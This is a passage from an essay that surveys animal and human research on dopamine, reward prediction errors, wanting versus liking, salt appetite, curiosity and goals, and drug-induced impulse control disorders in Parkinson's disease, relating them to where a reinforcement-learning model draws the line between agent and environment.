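In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to deliver a brief current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed hundreds of times an hour. One pressed more than 7,000 times in twelve hours, and the pressing almost stopped when the researchers turned off the current. The rats were getting something like a reward signal without any rewarding object. But the current excited every kind of cell near the electrode, so the researchers could not tell which chemical was responsible. According to Schultz and colleagues, later work found that pathways associated with dopamine neurons were among the best places to stimulate, and that rats often chose the stimulation over food and sex.

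This does not settle whether dopamine is the reward or the error, because

(R + c) + V(next) − V(previous) = [R + V(next) − V(previous)] + c.

Adding a fixed amount c to the error has the same effect as adding it to the reward, so a rat would learn to press the lever either way.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used a more precise method, optogenetics. They gave rats' dopamine neurons a light-sensitive channel so that laser light from an implanted fibre made them fire. The rats first learned over 14 or 15 sessions that a sound signalled sugar water. For the next four days a flashing light accompanied the sound, which would normally lead to blocking. In this phase, one group received one second of stimulation each time the sugar arrived. One control group received the same stimulation between trials, and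 another received laser light but had no light-sensitive channel.

A day later the researchers showed the rats the flashing light without giving them sugar. On the first trial, the rats that had received stimulation with their sugar spent more time at the sugar port than either control group. The artificial burst had apparently made them learn about the light as if the sugar had been a surprise. But the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant when averaged over all three test trials (p = 0.055).

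The results were clearer when the researchers used stimulation to offset the loss of an expected reward. They replaced the sugar with plain water, a poor substitute for rats that can drink freely at home. The control rats soon lost interest in the sound, but rats that received stimulation with the water lost much less. When nothing arrived, rats stimulated at the expected time also searched longer than the control rats, though not as long as before the sugar stopped. This difference remained the next day without stimulation.

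To test whether stimulation had simply made the sugar more rewarding, Steinberg's group paired stimulation with one of two flavours that the rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour. This is evidence against an increase in reward, but it also poses a slight problem for the prediction-error account, because an artificial error might be expected to raise the value of a flavour present at the time. In monkeys, stimulation did change preferences. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) reports that within 20 to 25 repetitions, the animals came to prefer a picture followed by juice and stimulation to one followed by juice alone.

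The dopamine burst at a cue could be either an error or a stored prediction. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues tested this by suppressing the burst in rats (*Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, 2020). Normally, a cue that already predicts a reward blocks learning about a second cue presented with it. If the burst were the prediction, suppressing it would make the reward surprising again and prevent this blocking. Blocking survived, but the rats could no longer learn that an earlier cue predicted the original one, as expected if the burst is an error that teaches them about earlier events.

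### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine makes animals want rewards, and that liking them depends on other chemicals. They use "liking" for the immediate reaction to a pleasant taste, which Berridge measures from facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter. They use "wanting" for the process that makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive enough for the animal to pursue.

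Wanting and liking usually occur together, but Berridge, Robinson and their colleagues separated them with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant areas stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved without tube feeding, but their faces reacted to sugar as before. According to a passage that Byrnes quotes, such animals will still eat food that someone puts in their mouths.

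Richard Palmiter's laboratory bred mice that cannot make dopamine in the neurons that normally release it. They move very little and starve within weeks of birth unless they receive L-DOPA, a drug the brain turns into dopamine. In 2005 Siobhan Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues tested such mice in a T-shaped maze with food at one end. During training, some received caffeine instead of L-DOPA to get them moving. When these mice later received L-DOPA, their choices showed that they had already learned where the food was. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

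If dopamine were the only reward signal or the only prediction error in the brain, these mice could not have learned. But they developed without normal dopamine, so other systems may have taken over some of its functions. The experiment shows that a mouse can learn about food without dopamine, but it doesn't show that ordinary mice do so.

Wanting and prediction errors are also compatible. Schultz and colleagues suggest that dopamine both teaches the brain and influences the next action, so one burst at the sight of a glass could do both. Wanting can enter the model as a multiplier, κ, that applies to a learned value when the animal chooses:

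strength of wanting = κ × V.

If V is 1 and κ falls from 1 to 0.05, the animal still knows what the water is worth but hardly moves towards it. *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* (Halbout, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar split in rats, whose dopamine pathways mattered for seeking a reward after a cue but not for collecting it.

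On this account, thirst could affect κ without going through the reward function. The thirsty person would then reach for the glass partly because thirst acts directly on the policy. A modeller who puts all of thirst's influence into r(s, a) leaves out this possibility.

### Errors about things that are worth nothing

Dopamine neurons also respond when no reward is involved. In the monkey recordings, a new stimulus often set off bursts for its first few presentations. In mouse experiments led by Kutlu (2022), new, neutral stimuli caused dopamine release that faded as the animals got used to them. Raising or lowering this release with light changed how well the mice later learned about the same stimuli. A defender of the reward account could answer that novelty is itself a primary reward, as it was for the worm-hunting bird in Singh and colleagues' simulation.

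This answer works less well for errors about familiar but worthless events. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) first let rats learn that one neutral cue followed another, and only later paired a cue with reward. Dopamine release tracked the rats' errors in predicting both the neutral cues and the reward. In experiments led by Chang, suppressing dopamine prevented rats from learning even when the only surprise was a change in the reward's flavour, with no change in its value.

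*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which rats received artificial bursts of dopamine while they learned which events followed which. The rats learned what followed the cues, but the cues themselves did not gain value. Steinberg's rats might similarly have gone to the port because they had learned that the flashing light signalled sugar, not because the light itself had gained value, and their behaviour would look the same either way.

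Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, reversed the usual order and presented a cue just after a reward. Rats normally learn both to link the cue to that particular reward and to treat the cue as a sign that the reward won't come. Suppressing dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue prevented both kinds of learning. The researchers suggest that dopamine is a general teaching signal.

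An animal with several needs would learn poorly from a single broadcast number. Schultz and colleagues warned in 1997 that an agent that can't tell which stimulus caused an error might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. A learner that also predicts flavours and sequences of events would avoid this. It would still be compatible with the reward hypothesis, which concerns an agent's goals and allows the agent to learn from errors unrelated to those goals.

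### Learning by looking back

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) questions whether dopamine signals reward prediction errors at all. In the standard account, an animal learns how often reward follows a cue. It could also wait until something important happens and then search its memory for the cause. These two ways of learning usually lead to the same beliefs, but not always. Suppose a tone always comes before water, and the experimenter then adds an equal number of drinks without a tone. Water still always follows the tone, but only half of the drinks now come after a tone. Jeong's group built a model of the second way of learning, called ANCCR, in which dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

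They compared the two accounts in eleven tests, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, where many researchers believe dopamine signals prediction errors. The simplest test gave untrained mice drops of sugar water at random, 12 seconds apart on average. As the mice got used to receiving sugar there, the prediction error should have shrunk slightly, but the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response did not grow merely because they were slow to find out that they liked sugar.

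In another test, a tone stopped leading to sugar. The mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but the tone kept causing dopamine release long afterwards. This response faded faster when the tone still led to sugar but extra drops arrived between trials. Jeong's group also lengthened the delay between the tone and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, although discounting should have made it smaller.

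Some of these results count against only some versions of the prediction-error model. A model that covers only the few seconds between tone and sugar has trouble explaining the effect of the extra sugar. If the model also covers the gaps between trials, the extra drops raise what the mouse expects before the tone, so the tone is less of an improvement and the dopamine response to it should fall. The growing response to random sugar is harder to explain this way.

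Qian and colleagues tested the two accounts by adding rewards that were either unannounced or preceded by a different cue. Both methods reduce the share of rewards that follow the original cue, so they should affect a purely backward-looking learner equally. The unannounced rewards weakened the original association more, which supports the forward-looking account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. If so, every announced reward still followed a familiar sort of cue, which protected the original association. This is plausible, but without a separate measurement of how similar the mice found the cues, it could be used to explain away almost any result.

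*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learn more from each pairing of cue and reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. If rewards come every ten minutes instead of every minute, the mice learn ten times as much from each pairing, so they learn as much in an hour from six rewards as from sixty. Standard models, in which more pairings in an hour mean more learning, don't account for this, though a backward-looking model does. A prediction-error model could perhaps account for it if the learning rate depended on the time since the last reward, but that dependence would need an explanation.

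### Other roles for dopamine

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose that dopamine sets the learning rate. They trained mice to expect water after a tone and kept their artificial stimulation close to natural levels. The effects fit a model in which dopamine determines how much the animal adjusts its policy after each experience, but not one in which dopamine carries an error. If strong bursts have effects that natural ones do not, that might explain some disagreements between stimulation studies.

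Other proposals keep the prediction error but say that different cells signal different errors. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues suggested that some dopamine neurons are more "optimistic" than others, meaning that they give more weight to positive errors than to negative ones. For example, if a drink is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, a predictor that weights both kinds of error equally settles at 0.5. One that gives positive errors three times the weight settles at 0.75, and one that gives negative errors three times the weight settles at 0.25. A drink worth 0.6 then produces a positive error for two of the predictors and a negative error for the third. Together, the predictors store some information about the range of possible rewards. Dabney's group found signs of this variety in recordings from mice.

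Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, that seem to reflect errors in predicting the animal's own actions. If a mouse seldom turns left on hearing a sound, the error is large when it does, whether or not the turn is rewarded. Such a signal strengthens whatever the animal keeps doing. On its own, it couldn't teach a mouse to find water, but it could turn a rewarded choice into a habit.

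Another problem is that dopamine sometimes rises steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, explain that the standard model can account for these ramps if value increases more and more steeply near the goal. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, observed the ramps only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials themselves.

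Dopamine neurons do not all respond alike. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) examined 44 reward-responsive dopamine neurons in healthy rats. Only 13 showed a statistically significant change in firing when a reward was unexpected, and only 7 when an expected reward was missing, though the group as a whole was consistent with reward prediction error theory. Dudhabhate and Costa regard the similarity between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors as one of the best-replicated findings in neuroscience, but expect researchers to improve the theory substantially or abandon it.

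This disagreement matters less for the agent's boundary than for theories of learning, because each account places the dopamine signal inside the agent. An error, a judgement about causes, a learning rate and a record of one's own habits all depend on the learner.

### Other transmitters

In 2002 Kenji Doya proposed that four neurotransmitters control different parts of learning. In his proposal, dopamine carries the prediction error and the other three adjust the learner's settings, with serotonin setting the discount factor, γ. Suppose an animal can have a sip worth 0.5 now or a full drink worth 1 in five steps. With γ = 0.9 the full drink is worth 0.59 now, so the animal waits, but with γ = 0.8 it is worth only 0.33, so the animal takes the sip.

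Doya proposes that noradrenaline controls how consistently an animal picks the best option. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is its estimated value, and Doya associates more noradrenaline with a higher β. If two actions have values of 1 and 0.5, the animal picks the better one 62% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 10. Doya also proposes that acetylcholine sets the learning rate, so that high levels make it easier both to learn and to overwrite old memories. Coddington's group instead attributes control of the learning rate to dopamine.

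The evidence for these assignments is weaker than for dopamine. Miyazaki, Doya and colleagues found in 2014 that mice waited longer for food when the researchers activated the mice's serotonin neurons, as the proposal requires. However, a chemical that made mice less inclined to move could also make them wait longer.

The same chemical can also have different roles in different animals. Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, studied crickets that learned to associate a smell with salt water. Their work suggests that dopamine carries prediction errors about punishment, while a related chemical, octopamine, carries prediction errors about reward. Any list of chemicals and their roles therefore holds only for particular circuits in particular animals.

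For mammals, the assignments look roughly like this:

| Chemical | Likely role | Side of the line | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angiotensin II, a hormone involved in thirst | State variable | Internal environment | Fairly firm |
| Opioids at sites that affect liking | Possibly part of the reward signal | Passes from environment to agent | Tentative |
| Dopamine, in short bursts | Prediction error or another teaching signal | Agent | Firm that it depends on learning, disputed what it encodes |
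| Dopamine, in its effect on wanting | Strength of the pull towards a reward | Agent | Good evidence from depletion, but unclear how it combines with learning |
| Serotonin, noradrenaline, acetylcholine | Settings of the learner | Agent | Tentative |

Angiotensin II is the easiest to classify. Injecting it into the brain of a rat that is no longer thirsty makes the rat drink again, as we would expect if it signals that the body needs water. Opioids are a candidate for the reward signal because opioid drugs at certain small sites in the brain make rats lick their lips more when they taste sugar. But a chemical can increase liking without being the signal that trains the learner, and nobody has shown that opioids are that signal.

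The reward signal may not have its own transmitter. Ju Tian and colleagues (2016) recorded from cells that connect directly to dopamine neurons in mice. They found information about the actual and predicted reward spread over several brain areas, and many of the cells carried a mixture of the two. In Barto's diagram, the reward passes from the critic to the agent as a single number, but in these mice much of it was combined with the agent's predictions before it reached the dopamine neurons.

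## Behavioural experiments: rewards that change with bodily need and with goals

If an animal's expectations changed only through prediction errors, becoming hungry or sated could not affect how much it wanted a familiar food until it had eaten that food again. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which Mollenauer trained rats to run along an alleyway for food. Hungry rats consistently ran faster than rats that had not been deprived of food. A third group, which trained hungry but ate before the test, slowed down immediately, before the rats could learn that food is less rewarding on a full stomach.

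A stored value for the alleyway would have been the same on the last hungry run and the first sated one. But the slower running is weak evidence by itself, because a meal might make a rat sluggish regardless of what it is running towards. A stricter test would use a change in need that makes an animal seek something it has always avoided.

### A repellent cue that becomes attractive

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) ran such a test with 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

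After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that imitate a lack of sodium, a state that laboratory rats almost never experience. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Every time they had tasted the salt solution, it had disgusted them. They did not become more interested in the sugar lever and still ignored the third one, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

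When sodium levels recovered, the salt lever became partly repellent again, although the rats had not tasted the very salty solution since the test. This reversal is less convincing than the first, because the rats had been drinking a weaker salt solution in the meantime and could have learned from it.

Suppose a salty taste gives a normal rat a reward of −1. After 50 pairings with the taste, the lever's stored value is close to −1. When the lever first appears while the rat is short of sodium, no salt has yet arrived to produce a prediction error, so the value is unchanged and the rat should retreat. Adding the sodium level to the state does not solve the problem, because the rat has no experience of the lever when short of sodium. A learner would have to start from a neutral guess or reuse the value it learned in the normal state, and neither would make it nibble the lever.

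The model also has to store what the lever predicts separately from what the predicted thing is worth:

value of lever = p(salty taste | lever) × r(salty taste, sodium level).

The rat learns the first term in training. If the second changes from −1 to +1 when sodium runs low, the value of the lever changes too, without any new experience. But the learner now needs a reward for a taste that it only expects, and in Barto's scheme the critic scores events as they happen. Either the learner has its own copy of the reward function, covering bodily states it has never been in, or the critic also responds to predicted tastes. The second possibility is close to Byrnes's idea that thoughts can bring real rewards. It has some support, because while the salt lever was out, before they had tasted any salt, over 80% of the rats licked their lips or paws as they do for pleasant tastes.

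Robinson and Berridge prefer a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which in simplified form is

wanting = r + log κ,

where r is the learned value and κ represents the state of the brain's motivational systems. This differs from multiplying the value by κ, since no positive multiplier can turn −1 into a positive number. With addition, a κ of about 7.4 has a logarithm of 2 and raises −1 to +1. Similarly, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* cites evidence that taste and bodily state combine additively. But if κ applied to every cue, the third lever would have risen from 0 to 2 and become attractive too. So κ has to be specific to salt, and the rat has to know that the lever predicts salt. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and argue that the rat needs only a memory of the taste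 and not of its having ever been good.

The idea that need acts directly on cues predates the experiment. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that hunger makes a learned cue for food more attractive, as it does the food itself. Salt may be an extreme case, however. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt made rats' dopamine neurons fire below their normal rate, but made them fire more than sugar did once the rats lacked sodium. The paper describes salt as the only known food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on its needs. Changes in hunger or thirst may usually affect how strongly a cue attracts an animal without making the cue repellent.

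### Changes of need that animals have to experience

Other experiments have had the opposite result. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 study by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let one group eat its fill and kept the other hungry. When pressing no longer delivered food, the two groups pressed equally often, as if the sated rats still expected to want it. When pressing did deliver food, the sated rats stopped after a few trials. Anthony Dickinson and Balleine use the term "incentive learning" for the process by which an animal finds out what an outcome is worth in a given state.

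An ordinary reinforcement learner would behave in the same way. Suppose it has learned that pressing is worth 1 when hungry, has never pressed when sated, and uses the same estimate for both states. Without food, it gets no information about what food is worth when sated. Once it receives food while sated, the reward of 0 produces prediction errors that lower the estimate within a few meals, and the learner soon switches to other actions. Only the estimate changes, since r(sated, food) was 0 from the start.

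Experiments with salt have found both patterns. Robinson and Berridge point to earlier experiments in which rats with a new need for sodium did not perform actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it again while in need. They suggest that the result depends on whether there is a distinctive cue. This might also explain why Mollenauer's rats slowed down at once while Balleine's kept pressing the lever, if the alleyway acted as a cue for food and the lever mainly as a means of getting it. Similarly, a person who always buys a bottle of water after a hot walk might buy one after a cool walk and find that they don't want it.

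Some learned rewards do not seem to follow the current value of what they predict. In a 2005 experiment that Rigoli describes, Parkinson and colleagues paired a cue with sugar water, and then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever just to produce the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself, so the reward function must be partly learned. In Barto's terms, though, the cue could instead have kept an out-of-date value stored inside the agent. As with the fear of unseen spiders, a longer test might distinguish these explanations, because only a stored value should fade.

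These results are all consistent with a fixed reward function that takes the state of the body as an input. How much the learner knows about that function varies between the experiments, and seems to depend on whether the learner is responding to a cue or choosing an action.

### Curiosity and what the learner already knows

In 1950 Harry Harlow and two colleagues gave four rhesus monkeys a metal puzzle held together by a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys got no food or other reward for opening it. Over twelve days they learned to take it apart, and afterwards they were much better at it than four monkeys that had only been given the puzzle already taken apart. Putting food in the puzzle tended to disrupt their performance.

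The monkeys might have learned earlier in life that handling objects leads to food, which would make the puzzle a secondary reward. This is harder to believe of infants, and Rigoli cites evidence that novelty and surprise motivate very young children even when they bring no other reward. Monkeys also seek information that they cannot use. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let two thirsty monkeys choose between seeing a symbol that revealed how much water was coming and one that revealed nothing. Both monkeys strongly preferred the informative symbol, even though their choice had no effect on the water.

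One common way to turn this into a reward function is to reward surprise,

r = −log₂ p(o),

where p(o) is the probability that the learner gave to an observation before making it. If a monkey gives a 10% chance to the hook coming loose when it lifts the pin, it earns about 3.3 when the hook does so. Once it knows how the puzzle works and gives the same event a 95% chance, it earns about 0.07. The puzzle has not changed and the monkey may be no more or less hungry, so neither the outside world nor the state of the body accounts for the difference.

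The novelty reward that Singh and colleagues gave their simulated bird avoids this difficulty because a simple counter can supply it without access to what the bird has learned. Surprise also depends on what the learner has learned from its experience. Two monkeys could watch the same demonstration and later be surprised by different things because only one had paid attention. A reward for surprise alone would also keep an animal watching television static, which is never predictable. Modellers can avoid this by rewarding a reduction in surprise, but the critic then has to compare the learner's predictions before and after each observation.

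Barto's scheme allows for this because he counts knowledge as part of the internal environment. But the knowledge that makes an event surprising is the same knowledge the agent is supposed to acquire by learning.

### Goals that make an image rewarding

A person can also make an outcome rewarding by deciding to aim for it. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, asked people to learn by trial and error which responses were correct. As feedback, people saw points in one condition and abstract images in another, where one image stood for success. A preprint of the study, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, describes the images as fractals that people had seen only once. People learned from the images, though less well than from points, and brain scans showed reward-like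 signals in regions associated with dopamine. The researchers also found evidence that the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, helped shape these signals.

*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) replicates the basic finding with images labelled "goal" and "nongoal". It also examines working memory, the short-term store that people use to keep an instruction in mind. Someone who forgets which image counts as the goal can't learn from seeing it, which may be one reason points work better. The paper proposes that learning is easier when people can reduce the goal to a simpler rule.

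A fixed reward for each image cannot describe this, because the same fractal could be a success in one task and a failure in the next. Adding the goal to the state solves the problem, as adding thirst did for the glass of water. This is easy in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the goal and can write it down. Rigoli also doubts whether people value an instructed goal in itself. They might follow the instructions to feel capable, to avoid boredom, or to obey or impress the experimenter. The image would then be a secondary reward whose value comes from something more stable, such as approval.

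Goals can also affect choices without changing how much people like the options. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, ran two studies with 30 people each. Participants rated how much they would like to have products such as kettles and headphones. They then saw sets of four products and picked the one they liked most in one block and the one they liked least in the other.

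Earlier studies had found that people decide faster when all the options are good, and researchers had often attributed this to reward. Frömer and colleagues found this too when people picked the best product, but when people picked the worst, good options slowed them down by a similar amount. After adjusting for how well the products suited the instruction, they found no significant effect of the products' overall appeal on speed in either study (p = 0.11 and 0.81). The pattern also held in follow-up experiments in which people only picked the worst product, or received one of the products at the end.

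In the second study, participants chose among products while lying in a brain scanner. Activity in regions that researchers associate with value followed how much better the chosen product suited the instruction than the others did, not how much more appealing it was. But the same regions also responded to the overall appeal of the set, and participants said they liked sets of good products whether they were asked to pick the best or the worst.

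So a modeller can't assume that every goal belongs in the reward function. In this experiment the instruction seems to have changed how people compared the products, much as thirst could act directly on the policy. McDougle's group found that the goal had a stronger effect, determining what people learned from an outcome.

### Outcomes that depend on the alternatives

People also judge an outcome by what else they could have had. Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri (2021) tested this in eight online experiments with 100 people each. Participants learned to choose between pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol gave a 75% chance of winning 10 points and the other a 25% chance, so they averaged 7.5 and 2.5 points. In other pairs the chances were the same but the prize was 1 point, so the symbols averaged 0.75 and 0.25 points.

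The researchers then offered new combinations, including the worse symbol from a 10-point pair against the better one from a 1-point pair. Many people chose the latter, although it paid less than a third as much on average. This makes sense if they had learned from rescaled payments,

r' = (payment − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

with the lowest and highest taken from the original pair. Winning then counts as 1 whether the prize is 1 point or 10, so the better symbol from the small pair has a value of 0.75 and the worse symbol from the large pair only 0.25.

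Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins proposed in 2023 that goals could explain such results. In their model, the learner receives the payment plus an internal reward for getting the best outcome available, so one point feels like a success when the alternative was nothing. Across seven studies, this model fitted people's choices at least as well as rescaling did.

If the alternatives are on the screen, a modeller can add them to the state and keep an ordinary reward function. But participants had to learn the range of possible payments during the task, so the reward again depends partly on their knowledge. Alternatively, the reward may have stayed the same and people may have stored it in a compressed form, as someone might remember doing well in an exam but forget the mark. Their later choices would be equally poor in either case.

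### The affective gradient hypothesis

Amitai Shenhav, one of the researchers behind the study of best and worst products, has since argued that goals do not drive behaviour at all. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) reports on a talk he gave in March 2026. According to the hypothesis, people represent a few possible outcomes and how each would feel, and adjust their actions towards those that would feel better. "Affect", his term for this feeling, includes strong emotions as well as the slight differences in comfort that people experience all day.

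Shenhav's main argument is that experiments can't show where goals come from, because the experimenter supplies them. Someone giving a talk wants to finish on time, avoid saying anything stupid and perhaps have lunch. If each goal had its own kind of value, something would have to decide between them, which would amount to another little person in the head. If a single scale of feeling covers all the goals, no such person is needed. The speaker doesn't have to keep choosing to stay on stage, because the thought of walking out mid-sentence feels terrible as soon as it occurs. Shenhav would presumably say that picking the best kettle when the task is to find the worst would also feel wrong, even though the kettle is nice.

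In support, he described work in which people listed their goals for the next day and the outcomes they expected from completing each one or leaving it undone. How bad they expected to feel about leaving a goal undone predicted what they pursued better than how good they expected to feel about completing it. This is suggestive, but already being committed to a goal may be what makes people expect to feel worse about dropping it.

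In the discussion, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether a reinforcement learning researcher could just call affect the reward and otherwise change nothing. Shenhav partly agreed, but said that reinforcement learning as usually practised assumes fixed goals and values worked out in advance, whereas his account needs only a few predictions about the near future. This difference separates his account from some learning algorithms more than from the reward hypothesis, which allows planning over any horizon.

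A more distinctive prediction is that the same representation of an outcome should drive both reflexive and deliberate behaviour. The salt experiments seem to conflict with this. Rats that lacked sodium approached the salt lever immediately, but in other studies they did not pursue actions that had earned salt until they had tasted it again. If one representation of salt drove both behaviours, salt should have begun to motivate both at the same time. Shenhav could reply that the lever brought the taste to mind and the actions did not. An experiment could test this by reminding rats of the taste just before they chose what to do, using a form of reminder they had not yet experienced as pleasant.

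### Moving goals and knowledge into the environment

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, accept that a model can treat hunger as external to the agent, like the presence of an apple. They find this harder to defend for moods and moral attitudes. A hamburger may be worth little to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less to a committed vegetarian, but it seems odd to call nervousness or vegetarianism a property of the environment.

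This objection is partly about words, since Barto's environment includes anything outside the learner, which can include private thoughts. It is also about how the variable changes. A researcher can measure blood sugar and predict how it will fall between meals without knowing the person's opinions. Vegetarians, however, may change their minds after reading a book, losing an argument or reconsidering an old one. To write a transition function for a vegetarian's commitment, a modeller would have to describe that reasoning, and the environment would then contain much of the learning and deciding that the agent was supposed to do.

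One solution is to use two learners, one that chooses goals and a second that is rewarded for meeting them. The goal is then part of the second learner's environment, just as the experimenter's instruction was for the people learning from fractals. For example, someone who decides to learn the piano could reward themselves for each scale they play without a mistake. But the first learner also needs a reward function, or it would have no reason to choose the piano over the violin. Its rewards can come from outside it if they are things like food, company and novelty, but if they depend on further goals that the person has chosen, the same problem recurs one level higher.

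Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn set points for things like financial stability and moral worth, and regulate them much as the body regulates hydration. Reward would then come from moving closer to a set point. They cite a 2019 study in which people had to keep their assets in balance, and chose according to both what was on offer and what they were short of. This is good evidence that an artificial need can work like thirst. But the task imposed the goal of balance, so the study does not explain how people acquire set points for honesty or financial security.

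Using two learners helps even less with curiosity. The second learner can receive its goal from the first, but its surprise when the puzzle opens depends on its own predictions. A modeller can put a copy of those predictions in the environment, but the copy must change whenever the learner does.

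## Patients, brain stimulation and surveys: what people do when the inner signal changes

A vegetarian who starts eating meat after reading a book can usually give a reason for the change. A drug or an electrode can change what people want without giving them a reason. People may regard the new desire as their own, as something imposed on them, or as a sign of something else. Their reactions are some evidence of where people would draw the line between agent and environment.

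### New urges on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, which makes it hard to move. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some of these patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call an impulse control disorder.

In the largest study, which covered more than 3,000 patients, 14% had an impulse control disorder, and a third of those had symptoms of more than one, according to *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a guideline from the German Society of Neurology. A French study that followed patients for five years found many more cases, since compulsions can come and go. The guideline reports that 46% of patients taking dopamine agonists developed a disorder in that time, but this figure may include patients who never took an agonist. *Evaluating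 impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* reports 17% for agonist users in a large study and over 50% for those followed for five years.

Other estimates vary even more. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reports figures from 2.6% to 34.8%. Much of this variation probably depends on how researchers count cases. In *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016), a specialist interviewed everyone whose first answers suggested a problem, and confirmed only 9 cases among 217 patients. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of patients had at least one impulsive behaviour, but the list included excessive hobbies and overuse of medication, and only 4.2% of patients gambled compulsively.

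Comparisons within one study are more useful. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* reports impulse control disorders in 12.7% of 613 Spanish patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. Higher doses of agonists carried a higher risk. The disease alone doesn't seem to be responsible. In *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients*, 18 of 103 patients who had not yet started medication screened positive, about the same proportion as among healthy people, and none met the formal criteria for a disorder.

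None of these studies assigned the drugs at random. The Spanish patients with compulsions had developed Parkinson's at a younger age, and doctors have tended to prefer agonists for younger patients, so age could explain part of the link. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were more common among people taking an agonist than among those who had stopped. People with the worst compulsions have the most reason to stop, which should make the behaviours look more common among former users, so the survey result is fairly good evidence that the drug has an effect.

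### What the patients say

*Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012* describes urges to shop that people experience as "irresistible, intrusive, and/or senseless". Someone who describes an urge this way treats it as an outside influence. But doctors define these disorders as a failure to resist an impulse that causes harm. A patient who took up betting, enjoyed it and could afford it would not count as a case, so the definition is more likely to pick out people who see their urges as outside influences.

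Few patients mention their impulsive behaviour unless someone asks. They may be ashamed, or they may not think that anything is wrong. Interview studies could help tell these reasons apart, but they tend to be small. *The Experience of Parkinson's Disease*, a review of such research, lists one study of impulsive behaviours, in which the researchers selected ten people because they had those behaviours. According to the German guideline, patients feel low when they stop gambling, so a person might find the urge alien and still miss acting on it.

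The Spanish patients with compulsions were also more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill, so the drug may have strengthened a motive they already had. A lifelong interest in horse racing still seems to be a person's own after a drug makes it stronger.

Some Parkinson's patients crave the medication itself and take it compulsively, even when they have no trouble moving. In the European survey, 9.4% of patients reported compulsive use. They seem to be pursuing the inner signal for its own sake, though they might also be trying to avoid feeling terrible when the drug wears off.

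### What the drug might be changing

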